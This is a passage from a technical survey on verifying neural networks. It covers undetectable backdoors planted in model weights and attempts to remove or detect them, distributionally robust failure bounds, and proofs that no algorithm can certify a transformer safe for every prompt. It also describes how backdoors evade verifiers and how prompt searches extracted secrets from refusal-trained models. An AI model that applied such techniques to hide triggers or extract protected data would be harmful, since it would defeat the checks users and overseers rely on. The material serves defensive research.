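Where such a backdoor exists, a sound, polynomial-time verifier can almost never certify balls large enough to include the trainer's change, even for honestly trained networks. It can't certify those balls for a backdoored network, because each contains a counterexample. If it often certified them for honest networks, running it would distinguish the two kinds of network, which contradicts undetectability. Conversely, the Lipschitz-bounded networks described earlier have efficient certificates, so nobody can plant a backdoor of this kind that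 works within the certified radius.

Another weakness of the cosine construction, which Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, is that an attacker without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides. Their own construction works for deep networks and gives the trainer a provable advantage. Even an observer with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish the backdoored weights from honestly trained ones.

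The construction requires whole-number inputs, a first layer of fixed Gaussian weights that compresses them, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The trainer's secret produces pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs, rather than small changes that flip a label. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends a related 2022 construction for ReLU networks to ordinary pre-trained image classifiers.

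### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A user who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. The 2022 paper proposes a form of randomized smoothing, which averages the model's outputs over noisy copies of the input. This works if the noise is much larger than the trainer's change to the input and the correct labels vary smoothly. A trainer who knows the noise level in advance can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. The trainer can also corrupt the neighbourhood of a chosen input x*, so that nearly all its noisy copies get the wrong label. In high dimensions, this has no noticeable effect on average accuracy.

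Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, avoid this problem by querying the model at random points instead of at x*. In one dimension, suppose the correct output is 3x + 1 on [0, 1], and the model is exact except on a failure set of probability p. The user picks two random points, draws a straight line through the model's outputs there, and reads off the line's value at x*. The answer can be wrong only if one of the two points lies in the failure set, which happens with probability at most 2p. This bound holds for every x*, including one the attacker chose, so an average guarantee about the model becomes a guarantee at each input.

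In n dimensions, the method samples two points on a line through x* so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed. It repeats this several times and takes the median of the results. The number of queries doesn't grow with n, but the method magnifies small inaccuracies in the model. To be accurate within δ at x*, the basic method needs a model that is accurate within δ/(20n) on most points. With 784 inputs, the model's error on those points must be about 16,000 times smaller than δ.

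The method also needs the correct outputs to be close to a linear function and the inputs to follow a known uniform distribution. The same paper has versions for polynomials and for some functions of yes/no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. Image labels are not known to have any such structure.

Another approach is to catch the backdoor when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

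1. The attacker chooses a distribution D and a function f from a known class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class that differs from f at x*, but on at most a share ε of D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

Whether the defender can win depends on the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of points to which its functions can give every possible combination of labels. With unlimited computation, the best defender's error is of the order of ε times the VC dimension. This defender repeatedly predicts the label at the given input, each time using the function's values on a small random sample of other inputs, then takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the function's output, the input is probably a trigger.

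Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender exists for polynomial-size circuits, a class broad enough to include most practical programs. They also show that defence is impossible if the attacker picks the trigger instead of having it drawn at random. A trainer who wants one particular loan approved picks the trigger, so the positive result doesn't cover that case.

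### When a tiny failure set is close to almost everything

Many attackers can't submit arbitrary inputs but can make small changes to ordinary ones. They succeed if most inputs drawn from D are close to the failure set. In some high-dimensional distributions, this is true of every failure set, however small its probability, because of an effect called concentration of measure.

Take a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. Each of its coordinates is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n, so for large n nearly all points lie close to the equator, whichever direction counts as north. Let the failure set have probability μ. A classical theorem says that the set of this size with the greatest average distance from a random point is a cap around a pole. Even this cap has to extend down to a height of Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n above the equator, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse Gaussian function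 from the smoothing formula. A typical point lies near the equator, so the average distance to a failure is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

For μ = 10⁻⁶, this is 0.21 in 500 dimensions and 0.05 in 10,000, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart. The same argument gives a lower limit on the nested failure probability, shown here for 500 dimensions and a failure probability of one in a million.

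| Radius of the ball | Share of balls that contain a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | At least 0.6% |
| 0.2 | At least 39% |
| 0.3 | At least 98% |

This explains the sphere experiment, where the average distance to the nearest error was 0.18. Gilmer and colleagues trained three architectures on different amounts of data, and whenever errors were common enough to measure, the distances were close to the theoretical maximum. So on this data, the only way to move errors much further away is to make them much rarer.

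The theorem doesn't apply to a network that makes no errors. A network designed for this task, with squaring instead of ReLU as its activation function, learned a perfect boundary from 50 million training points. When trained on only a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random samples, but its weights showed that it still misclassified some points.

Natural images aren't spread evenly over a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues found that handwritten digits vary far more in a few directions than in the rest. If the failure set is the most extreme 1% of digits along the main direction, the average distance from a digit to that set is 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to an error was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow errors about five times further away, so it can't explain why the network's errors are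 so close.

Direct measurements support this. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimates from samples how quickly small sets expand in image data, and concludes that concentration isn't the only reason for adversarial examples. With tighter estimates, *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) finds that concentration shouldn't be considered the main cause on the image benchmarks tested. Human vision also suggests that robust classification of natural images is possible. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if most of the data lies in small regions of the input space, and shows that the impossibility results need not apply to such data. The sphere example still shows that a very low failure probability doesn't by itself imply that failures are far from ordinary inputs.

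### Learning when to abstain

The collapse described at the start of this section depends on the network having to answer every input. If it may abstain, some guarantees still hold even when the attacker can submit anything. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser and colleagues consider a learner with n labelled training examples from a distribution P. An attacker who knows the trained classifier h then takes n fresh inputs from P and replaces any number of them with inputs of their choice. The learner sees this test set without labels and decides which inputs to answer.

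The Rejectron algorithm looks for a second classifier, from the same hypothesis class as the trained classifier h, that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such classifier remains. If the attacker submits one misclassified input thousands of times, a classifier that labels that input differently will disagree with h on thousands of test inputs, so Rejectron abstains on all of them.

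The proof is short. Suppose the correct labelling function belongs to the class. It agrees with h on every training example, so if h still made many errors on the test inputs it answered, the correct function would itself be a rival and the search would have continued. Unnecessary rejections are also rare. Rejectron never rejects a training example, and fresh inputs from P resemble the training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, both the share of test inputs answered wrongly and the share of the original fresh inputs that it would reject are at most

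√((2d/n)·log₂(2n)) + (1/n)·log₂(1/δ),

where d is the VC dimension of the class. For intervals on a line, d is 2, and a million training examples bring the bound down to about 0.9%.

This guarantee holds for every test set the attacker could construct, but it only limits the error rate. A 0.9% limit still allows about 9,000 wrong answers in a batch of a million inputs. An attacker who needs only one success can hide a failing input among ordinary ones, and Rejectron may answer it. The method therefore protects against spam better than against a single disastrous input. An attacker can also make the system abstain on every input they replace, so the guarantee limits rejections only on ordinary data.

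The bound also requires a lot of data for large models. If d were a million, getting the bound down to 10% would take about 7 billion labelled examples, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can do much better. The learner also needs a whole batch of test inputs before deciding, and the correct labels mustn't change between training and use.

Later work varies these conditions. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) lets the learner reject the whole test distribution instead of single inputs. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that the two approaches are equivalent when the learner must succeed for every training distribution. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends Rejectron to sequences of decisions, where the system can hand control to an expert partway through.

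## Guarantees for every distribution within a stated distance

Many changes in a network's inputs after testing are milder than those an attacker who can submit anything could cause. For example, a camera ages, fog becomes more common, or a hospital starts to treat older patients. A distributionally robust claim covers such changes by requiring the failure bound p to hold under every distribution D′ in an ambiguity set.

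In 1958, Herbert Scarf used this idea to decide how much stock a newsvendor should order when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*). His set contained every distribution with that mean and variance. Many later sets instead contain every distribution within a stated distance, the radius, of a reference distribution D. The guarantee depends heavily on the choice of distance measure.

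### Moving probability or reweighting it

The Wasserstein distances in the first section depend only on how far probability mass moves. Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with I.I.D. Structure*, allow more general transport costs. If moving a unit of mass from z₀ to z costs c(z, z₀), the distance is

W(D′, D) = the smallest possible average of c(z, z₀),

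over all ways of pairing inputs z from D′ with inputs z₀ from D. When the cost is the distance between z and z₀, this is the 1-Wasserstein distance. Moving 1% of the probability by 0.2, for example, costs 0.002.

A φ-divergence leaves the probability where it is and measures how much its weights change. Let w(x) be the density of D′ at x divided by the density of D. Averaging over D, common choices are

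Kullback–Leibler (KL): E[w ln w]

χ²: E[(w − 1)²]

Hellinger: √(1 − E[√w]).

Total variation, another member of the family, is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any event. None of these depends on how far apart inputs are, so if D produces neither a neighbouring image nor static, moving some probability to either one counts the same.

The divergences also differ in whether D′ may contain inputs that D never produces. Kuhn and colleagues show that the KL and χ² sets exclude all such distributions, whatever the radius. Suppose D is uniform on [0, 0.5] and the network is the tent from the first section, which fails only near 0.7. Every distribution in any KL set around D then has zero failure probability, although a single reading near 0.7 could cause a failure. Swapping D and D′ in the KL formula allows new inputs but requires D′ to still produce everything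 that D produces. Hellinger and total variation sets allow a limited share of new inputs. Wasserstein sets allow them too, but probability placed on new inputs uses up more of the radius the farther they are from the old ones.

For D uniform on [0, 1], the table shows the smallest radius at which the tent's failure probability can rise from one in a million to 1%.

| Distance | Radius needed | New inputs allowed |
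|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.010 | A limited share |
| Hellinger | 0.070 | A limited share |
| KL | 0.082 | None |
| χ² | 100 | None |
| 1-Wasserstein | 0.000025 | Yes, at a cost |

These radii aren't on a common scale, but the χ² radius is large because raising the failure probability to 1% multiplies the weight of the failing inputs by 10,000, and χ² squares that change. In general, a χ² radius of r limits the new failure probability to p + √(r·p(1 − p)), so rare failures stay fairly rare. The Wasserstein radius is tiny because it depends on how far probability moves, and failing inputs lie right next to ordinary ones.

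### A price on transport

A Wasserstein set contains infinitely many distributions, but the worst case over all of them reduces to a search over a single number. Let ℓ(z) be the loss at input z. For a failure claim, ℓ is 1 if z fails and 0 otherwise. Take any D′ with transport cost at most ρ, and pair each input z with the z₀ it came from. For any γ ≥ 0,

E[ℓ(z)] ≤ γρ + E[ℓ(z) − γc(z, z₀)],

because the average cost is at most ρ. The right-hand side can only grow if each z₀ moves to the most damaging z available:

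E[ℓ(z)] ≤ γρ + E[sup over z of (ℓ(z) − γc(z, z₀))].

This bound no longer mentions D′, so it holds for every distribution in the set, whatever γ is. The best choice of γ gives the dual formula

worst case = inf over γ ≥ 0 of {γρ + E[sup over z of (ℓ(z) − γc(z, z₀))]}.

The steps above prove only that the worst case is at most the right-hand side. Kharitenko and colleagues recently stated a general version of the theorem that the two sides are equal.

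γ acts as a price per unit of transport. For a failure claim, moving z₀ to the nearest failure gains 1 and costs γ·d(z₀), where d(z₀) is the transport cost of getting there. The expectation is therefore E[max(0, 1 − γ·d(z₀))], a form that Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, use to study classifiers.

For the tent, inputs within 1/γ of the failure interval on either side are worth moving, and the formula becomes

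γρ + 0.000001 + 1/γ.

With ρ = 0.000025, the best value of γ is 200. The two terms containing γ are then 0.005 each, and the worst-case failure probability is 1.0001%. A poor choice of γ still gives a valid bound, such as about 1.25% for γ = 100.

Moving the inputs closest to the failure interval first gives the same answer, because it creates the most failures for a given average distance moved. The closest 1% of inputs are on average 0.0025 from the interval, so moving them into it uses the whole allowed average distance, 0.01 × 0.0025. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that a classifier trained against this worst case maximises the average distance to misclassification among its most vulnerable inputs. On a finite test set, if the allowed distance ρ is small enough, the worst case moves probability only from the correctly classified image closest to misclassification. If that image is a distance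 η from misclassification, the worst-case error rate is the ordinary error rate plus ρ/η.

For a large image classifier, finding d exactly requires a complete verifier, which is slow even on small digit classifiers. But any guaranteed lower limit on d also gives a valid bound, so radii from randomized smoothing or Lipschitz bounds can replace d in the formula. If 60% of D has a certified radius of at least R, choosing γ = 1/R bounds the worst-case error rate by 40% + ρ/R. This is the first section's bound for Wasserstein sets, which is a special case of the dual.

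### The certificate for smooth losses

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) avoids a separate verifier by making the inner search easy. Its transport cost is usually the squared L2 distance. It requires a smooth loss, whose gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. The loss then curves upwards at a rate of at most L, while γc curves upwards at a rate of at least γ. When γ exceeds L, the difference ℓ(z) − γc(z, z₀) curves downwards everywhere, so it has one peak, and gradient ascent finds it.

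ReLU networks have kinks, so they don't meet the condition. Sinha and colleagues prove that the inner search is NP-hard for these networks, and use a smoother activation function, the exponential linear unit, instead. Training alternates between moving each example to its most damaging position and updating the weights on the moved examples, which takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

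The certificate estimates the dual formula from n training examples. With high probability,

worst-case average loss ≤ γρ + average over the examples of sup over z of (ℓ(z) − γc(z, zᵢ)) + sampling error.

The bound holds for every radius ρ, but the smoothness condition sets a minimum for γ, so the γρ term can make the bound loose at large radii. On handwritten digits, Sinha and colleagues used a γ of about 0.37. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69, because the model gives the correct label a probability of at most one half. With cross-entropy, γρ alone would therefore push the bound on the error rate above 100% at an average squared distance of 1.9. This corresponds to a typical distance of about 1.4, compared with the digits' average L2 length of 9.2.

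The digit experiment also falls short of a full proof. The condition that makes the inner search reliable held for 98% of the training images, so gradient ascent might have missed the maximum for the rest. The plotted certificates leave out the sampling error, which grows with the number of parameters because the theorem covers every network in the class at once. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the complete bounds may be too large for security-critical use.

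A fresh test set removes most of that second problem. If the network and γ are fixed in advance and the loss lies between 0 and 1, each term in the average also lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is 0.012 at 95% confidence, however many parameters the network has.

### A bound that needs only the error rate

Divergence sets lead to much simpler certificates. In Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, the bound uses only the mean, variance and upper limit of the loss under D. For a classifier with error rate e and a Hellinger radius of ρ, the new error rate is at most

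e + 2(1 − ρ²)√(ρ²(2 − ρ²))·√(e(1 − e)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2e),

provided ρ² ≤ 1 − √e. With e = 10% and ρ = 0.1, the three terms are 0.100, 0.084 and 0.016, so the bound is 20%.

The formula has a geometric explanation. Weber and colleagues represent each distribution as a vector of length 1, the square root of its density. The angle between two such vectors has cosine 1 − ρ², where ρ is their Hellinger distance. An error rate of e corresponds to the angle whose sine is √e, and changing the distribution can increase that angle by at most arccos(1 − ρ²). For an error rate of 10%, the angle is 18.4 degrees. A distance of 0.1 adds at most 8.1 degrees, giving 26.5 degrees, which corresponds to an error rate of about 20%.

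| Error rate under D | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 7.9% | 17.3% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 5.7% | 14.0% | 25.4% |
| 10% | 14.6% | 20.0% | 32.4% | 46.4% |

The top row shows that the bound is little help when failures must be very rare. At a distance of 0.1, a failure probability of one in a million can rise to 2%, and making the original probability smaller barely lowers that figure. Within a Hellinger radius of ρ, a share of up to ρ²(2 − ρ²) of the inputs can be entirely new, which is 2% at ρ = 0.1, and the bound must cover the case where all of them fail.

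Weber and colleagues coloured the digits 0 to 4 green and 5 to 9 red, trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart, and then swapped the colours. The classifier had learned to rely on colour, so it was perfect on the training set but failed on the swapped images. If such a classifier gets every swapped image wrong, replacing 2% of the inputs with swapped ones produces a Hellinger distance of 0.1 and a 2% error rate, which is exactly what the formula allows at that distance.

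The method treats the network as a black box, so its size doesn't matter. Weber and colleagues applied it to EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, on ImageNet's 1,000 labels and obtained the first informative bounds of this kind at that scale, which hold with 99% confidence. They also generated 100,000 random changes in how often each label occurs, using CIFAR-10 and a collection of restaurant and business reviews. The measured errors stayed well within the bounds, since random changes rarely hit the worst case and the bound also covers many changes unrelated to label frequencies.

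On a synthetic problem with two input variables, where both kinds of distance are easy to compute, the bound of Sinha and colleagues quickly became too loose to be useful as the inputs shifted. It also got looser for larger networks, while the Hellinger bound hardly changed. But having only two variables favours the Hellinger distance, because small differences add up across variables. Suppose an image has 784 pixels that vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a brighter lamp adds 0.02 to each. No image moves by more than 0.02 in the L∞ norm, but the Hellinger distance between the old and new images is 0.99, and the resulting bound on the error rate is at least 99.9%. Transport distances are therefore better suited than Hellinger to shifts that change every image slightly, while Hellinger is better for shifts that change a few images a lot.

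### From one distribution to all of them

Changing the ambiguity set turns the robust claim into each of the simpler ones.

| Ambiguity set | Resulting claim |
|---|---|
| D alone (radius zero) | Distributional |
| ∞-Wasserstein radius ε around a single input x₀ | Pointwise, on the ball around x₀ |
| ∞-Wasserstein radius ε around D | Nested |
| All distributions on the domain | Global |

The pointwise and global rows hold for any p below 1, for the same reason as with unrestricted attackers in the previous section. The nested row is Pydi and Jog's result from the first section, and it also follows from the dual formula. Let transport be free up to a distance of ε and impossible beyond it. Each input then moves to the worst point in its ball, so the worst case is

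E[max of ℓ(x′) over x′ in B(x, ε)], where x comes from D.

*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) starts from this average of ball-wise worst cases, then gives the attacker more freedom. Under the 2-Wasserstein distance, only the root mean square of the changes has to stay below ε, so an attacker who leaves half of the images unchanged can move the other half by √2·ε. The best strategy is to leave images the network already misclassifies unchanged, move those close to a boundary a little, and move the others further.

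In tests on leading CIFAR-10 networks trained to withstand attacks, average accuracy under an L∞ budget of 8/255 was 57.7% when the limit applied to each image and 45.5% when it applied to the root mean square of the perturbation sizes across images. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the figures were 75.8% and 61.7%. A network's certified accuracy at a given radius therefore doesn't guarantee the same accuracy over a 2-Wasserstein set of that radius.

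The measured accuracy depends heavily on the choice of attack. With a loss function designed for attacking individual images, the same shared L∞ budget left accuracy at 79.0%, because the attack kept perturbing images that were already misclassified. All of these figures come from attacks, so they are upper bounds on the true worst-case accuracy.

Bai and colleagues also estimate the worst case from the size of the loss gradients. For one common architecture, this took about half a second per 100 images, compared with 401 seconds for a standard set of attacks. The estimate is accurate only as the radius shrinks to zero. At a radius of 8/255, the supposed lower limit on some networks' accuracy was higher than their measured accuracy under attack, so the estimate isn't a certificate at that radius.

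Training against shared budgets helps somewhat. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) trained five already robust CIFAR-10 networks for up to 20 more passes through the original training images. The table gives accuracy before and after this training, with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Earlier training data | No attack | Limit per image | Shared budget |
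|---|---|---|---|
| Original images (2019 network) | 84.9% → 83.7% | 57.1% → 60.0% | 43.0% → 50.5% |
| Original images (2024 network) | 86.5% → 85.4% | 60.1% → 62.1% | 43.8% → 53.4% |
| Extra real images | 89.5% → 85.9% | 66.4% → 63.4% | 51.0% → 52.1% |
| 20 million synthetic images (first network) | 92.2% → 88.9% | 70.9% → 68.7% | 53.2% → 58.0% |
| 20 million synthetic images (second network) | 92.4% → 91.5% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 52.1% → 55.9% |

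Every network improved against attacks with a shared budget but lost some ordinary accuracy. The three that had used extra data also became weaker against attacks with a limit per image. Bai and colleagues suggest that avoiding this loss may require training from scratch against both kinds of attack, which would take much more computation.

### Known averages and tail risk

An engineer may know the mean and covariance of the inputs from measurements but not the shape of their distribution. The ambiguity set then contains every distribution with that mean and covariance, with no radius to choose. This requires a wide safety margin. For two inputs, the margin must extend about 4.5 standard deviations from the mean to contain 90% of the probability under every such distribution, compared with about 2.1 for a Gaussian.

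*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) combines this set with a limit on how bad failures are. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level ε is the average loss over the worst fraction ε of cases. If a loss above zero counts as a failure, a CVaR of at most zero implies that the probability of failure is at most ε. It also rules out rare but enormous losses, which a bound on the failure probability alone would allow.

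Kishida checks the worst CVaR over the whole set by first replacing each ReLU with quadratic inequalities that it always satisfies. Kishida then solves a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem over matrices, to look for a combination of these inequalities that proves the output requirement. The matrix in this program has one row for each input and hidden neuron, plus one more, so it grows quickly with the size of the network.

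The classification experiment used a digit network with 64 inputs and 32 hidden neurons. Kishida generated inputs from six types of distribution, all meant to have the mean and covariance of real images of a 6, and measured the lead of the label "6" over the highest-scoring other label. The network classified every Gaussian input correctly, with an average lead of 4.28 in the worst 20% of cases. For a Student's t-distribution, which produces extreme values more often, it classified 94.3% of inputs correctly, and the average lead in the worst 20% of cases fell to −0.09.

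A proof that the worst 20% have a positive average lead under every distribution in the set would rule out that last result. Kishida calls the result a tail failure but doesn't reconcile it with the guarantee, so the experiment doesn't confirm that the method protects this classifier against heavy-tailed inputs.

### Can anyone know that deployment stays within the radius?

All the guarantees above are conditional. If D′ lies in the ambiguity set, the failure probability is at most p. No analysis of the network can determine whether next year's inputs will satisfy that condition. This is the main objection to distributionally robust claims, and how serious it is depends on where the radius comes from.

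Sometimes the distance comes from a physical limit. If a manufacturer guarantees that a sensor's readings are never off by more than 0.02, the distribution of measured inputs is within an ∞-Wasserstein distance of 0.02 of the distribution of true inputs. As long as the true inputs still follow D, the claim that the measured distribution is within 0.02 of D is as reliable as the sensor's specification.

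Another option is to estimate the radius from data. Kharitenko and colleagues write that the set should be large enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence, but not so large that extra distributions make the guarantee needlessly weak. If deployment inputs come from D and the reference is a sample of N inputs from D, the Wasserstein distance between D and the sample shrinks as N grows. The general bound on this distance that Bai and colleagues cite in their 2023 paper shrinks like N^(−1/n) for n input dimensions. Halving that bound takes 32 times as many samples with five inputs, and about 10⁹²⁵ times as many with the 3,072 values of a small colour photograph. Stronger assumptions can remove this dependence on n, but the estimated radius still covers only sampling error, not a change in the distribution after testing. A Clopper–Pearson bound handles sampling error with far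 less data.

Knowing the structure of a shift can reduce the set of distributions that a guarantee must cover. Kharitenko and colleagues study inputs that remain independent and identically distributed after the shift. One of their examples has two inputs, each allowed to shift by a squared distance of up to ρ. The worst-case expected value of half their squared difference is ρ, but it would be 2ρ if the inputs could shift jointly in any way.

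Testers can sometimes go further and identify the change itself. Weber and colleagues use the term covariate shift for a change in how often inputs occur while the correct label for each input stays the same. If the density ratio w is known, the new failure probability is simply the weighted average

E[w(x)·ℓ(x)], where x comes from D.

Suppose 5% of test images show fog, and the network fails on 10% of foggy images and 1% of clear ones, so its overall failure rate is 1.45%. At a new site with fog in 30% of images, each foggy test image gets a weight of 6 and each clear one a weight of 0.74, which gives a failure rate of 3.7%. The Hellinger distance between the two sites is 0.25. A bound based on that distance alone would be 21%, because it must hold for every distribution within that distance.

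Weighting reduces precision. In this example, 10,000 weighted images estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 1,900 drawn directly from the new site. It also works only if fog at the new site looks like fog in the tests. If the new site has snow and the tests had none, weighting cannot make up for the missing images.

Monitoring can catch some of these surprises. Reviewers who check 300 random inputs have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a new kind that makes up 1% of the total. But if they check 100 inputs a day, this takes three days, and a system that processes a million inputs a day will have processed about 30,000 of the new kind by then. Reviewers would almost certainly miss an attacker who submits ten failing inputs a day.

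Measuring the distance between full distributions is harder than spotting new inputs. Weber and colleagues call estimating the Hellinger distance from realistic data a largely open problem. Operators can instead compare simple summaries, such as the share of foggy images. The Hellinger distance between the summaries is never larger than the distance between the full distributions. A large distance between summaries can therefore show that the input distribution has left the permitted set, but a small one doesn't show that it is still inside.

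These replies answer the objection when someone knows the mechanism of the change, but not when the change is unforeseen. For unforeseen changes, calculating the radius is more useful than assuming it. For example, a classifier with a 1% error rate keeps its error below 5% on every distribution less than 0.088 away in Hellinger distance. Replacing about 1.5% of its inputs with entirely new ones would produce a change of that size. An operator who has seen larger changes between earlier sites therefore knows not to rely on the 5% limit at the next one.

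## Proofs and impossibility results about every prompt

A language model reads a prompt and writes a response, both of which are sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary). The claim "no prompt makes the model do this" is global, like the claims about whole aircraft domains, but it differs from them in three ways. Prompts are discrete, so an attacker swaps one token for another instead of shifting a number slightly. Responses are usually random, because the model computes a probability for every next token and then draws one. Whether a response is harmful can't be read from the sign of a score, so an oracle has to judge the text.

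Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, state the claim for leaks of protected information, but the same form works for any behaviour an algorithm can recognise. Let J(y) be 1 if the oracle flags the response y and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability of a prompt p is

q(p) = P[J(y) = 1], where y is the model's random response to p,

and the all-prompts claim is

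q(p) ≤ τ for every prompt p in the domain.

Setting τ to zero usually makes the claim false. The softmax gives every token a positive probability, so every harmful text has some chance of appearing after every prompt, unless the sampler discards unlikely tokens or always picks the most likely one.

The claim is still very strong when τ is small but positive, because an attacker who submits n prompts succeeds with probability at most nτ, even if they know the weights and read each response before writing the next prompt. In a conversation, each turn counts as a prompt that includes everything before it. A bound on the average over typical prompts does not protect against such an attacker in this way.

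The domain is finite but enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens. A computer testing a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10²⁷.

Feng and Stiller made a domain of prompts small enough to check completely. They fine-tuned two open models to memorise invented 16-character secrets and then to refuse to reveal them. Each prompt had four parts, such as the user's claimed role and the output format, with eight options for each part, which gave 8⁴ = 4,096 prompts per secret. The models always chose the most likely token. In 18 of the 48 pairs of a secret and a fine-tuned model, the model did not reveal the secret in response to any of the prompts.

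The verdict covers only the 4,096 prompts, run one at a time. One of those 18 models leaked the secret on one prompt when Feng and Stiller ran the same prompts in batches of eight. Rounding differences like those Szász and colleagues exploited are a likely cause. A separate search that could use prompts outside the 4,096 also recovered the secret from that model.

### Can an algorithm decide the claim?

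For larger domains, a verifier must reason about the network instead of running it on every prompt. Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers let each position collect information from other positions, weighted by relevance scores. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study a simpler relative, the transformer encoder, which reads a whole text and returns one number. They ask whether any text makes the encoder return 1. If 1 means "violation", the answer "no" means that no text causes a violation, which is the global claim.

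This problem is provably undecidable for a class of idealised encoders, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for all of them. These encoders accept texts of any length, calculate exactly, and use "hardmax" attention, which attends only to the positions with the highest score.

The proof uses a tiling puzzle. There is a finite set of tile types, with rules about which types may be next to each other. The player fills a staircase with one tile in the first row, two in the second, and so on. The first and last tiles must be of given types, but the staircase can have any number of rows. No algorithm can tell for every set of tiles whether a valid staircase exists, because tiles can encode the steps of any computer program.

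Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange build an encoder that checks solutions, taking as input the staircase written out row by row. The first two layers work out each tile's row and column. The third checks the rules for each tile against the tile before it, the tile after it and the tile in the same column of the next row. The fourth combines the results. The encoder returns 1 exactly when the text describes a valid staircase, so an algorithm that could decide whether some text makes it return 1 would also solve the puzzle.

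If a violating text exists, a search through all texts in order of length will eventually find one. But no algorithm can confirm, for every safe encoder in the class, that no such text exists. A sound verifier may still prove many particular encoders safe.

Real transformers use softmax attention instead of hardmax, and the 2024 proof left open whether the problem is undecidable for them too. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, show that it is, even with two attention layers and no information about word order. Their transformers can test polynomial conditions on how often each token occurs, and no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. For example, such a transformer could accept only texts with x copies of "a" and y copies of "b", where y is at least 1 and

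x² = 61y² + 1.

The smallest solution has x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980, so the shortest accepted text is almost 2 billion tokens long. Testing only shorter texts would never find an accepted one.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange showed that limiting the length of the text or the precision of the arithmetic makes the problem decidable.

| Arithmetic | Length of the text | Result |
|---|---|---|
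| Exact | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Bits grow with the logarithm of the length | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Exact | At most n, with n written in unary | NP-complete |
| Exact | At most n, with n written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Fixed number of bits | Unlimited | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

NEXPTIME is like NP but allows exponential rather than polynomial time to check a solution. The two rows with a length limit describe the same task and differ only in how the problem states the limit. A limit of a million takes a million marks in unary but only 20 digits in binary, so in the binary version a text of the permitted length is exponentially longer than the written limit. Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the problem's description, which is why the binary version belongs to a harder class. NEXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time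 algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

Fixed precision helps because an encoder with b-bit numbers can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so a long enough text contains stretches whose removal would not change the output. If the positional encoding also repeats regularly, as is common in practice, any encoder that accepts some text accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size.

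Masking can make even this bound too small. With a mask, each position can attend only to earlier positions, as in language models, or only to later ones. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies fixed-precision transformers with masks in which each position attends to exactly one other. The length of the shortest accepted text can then be doubly exponential in the transformer's size, and the problem is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with exponential memory. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) finds a similar pattern for state space models, the main rival to transformers. The problem is undecidable in general and NP-complete when the input has a length limit written in unary.

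A language model also uses its earlier output as input when it generates text. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves that transformers that write out intermediate steps can carry out any computation. If there is no limit on how much such a model can write, no algorithm can determine in general whether it will ever produce a given word, even for a single known prompt.

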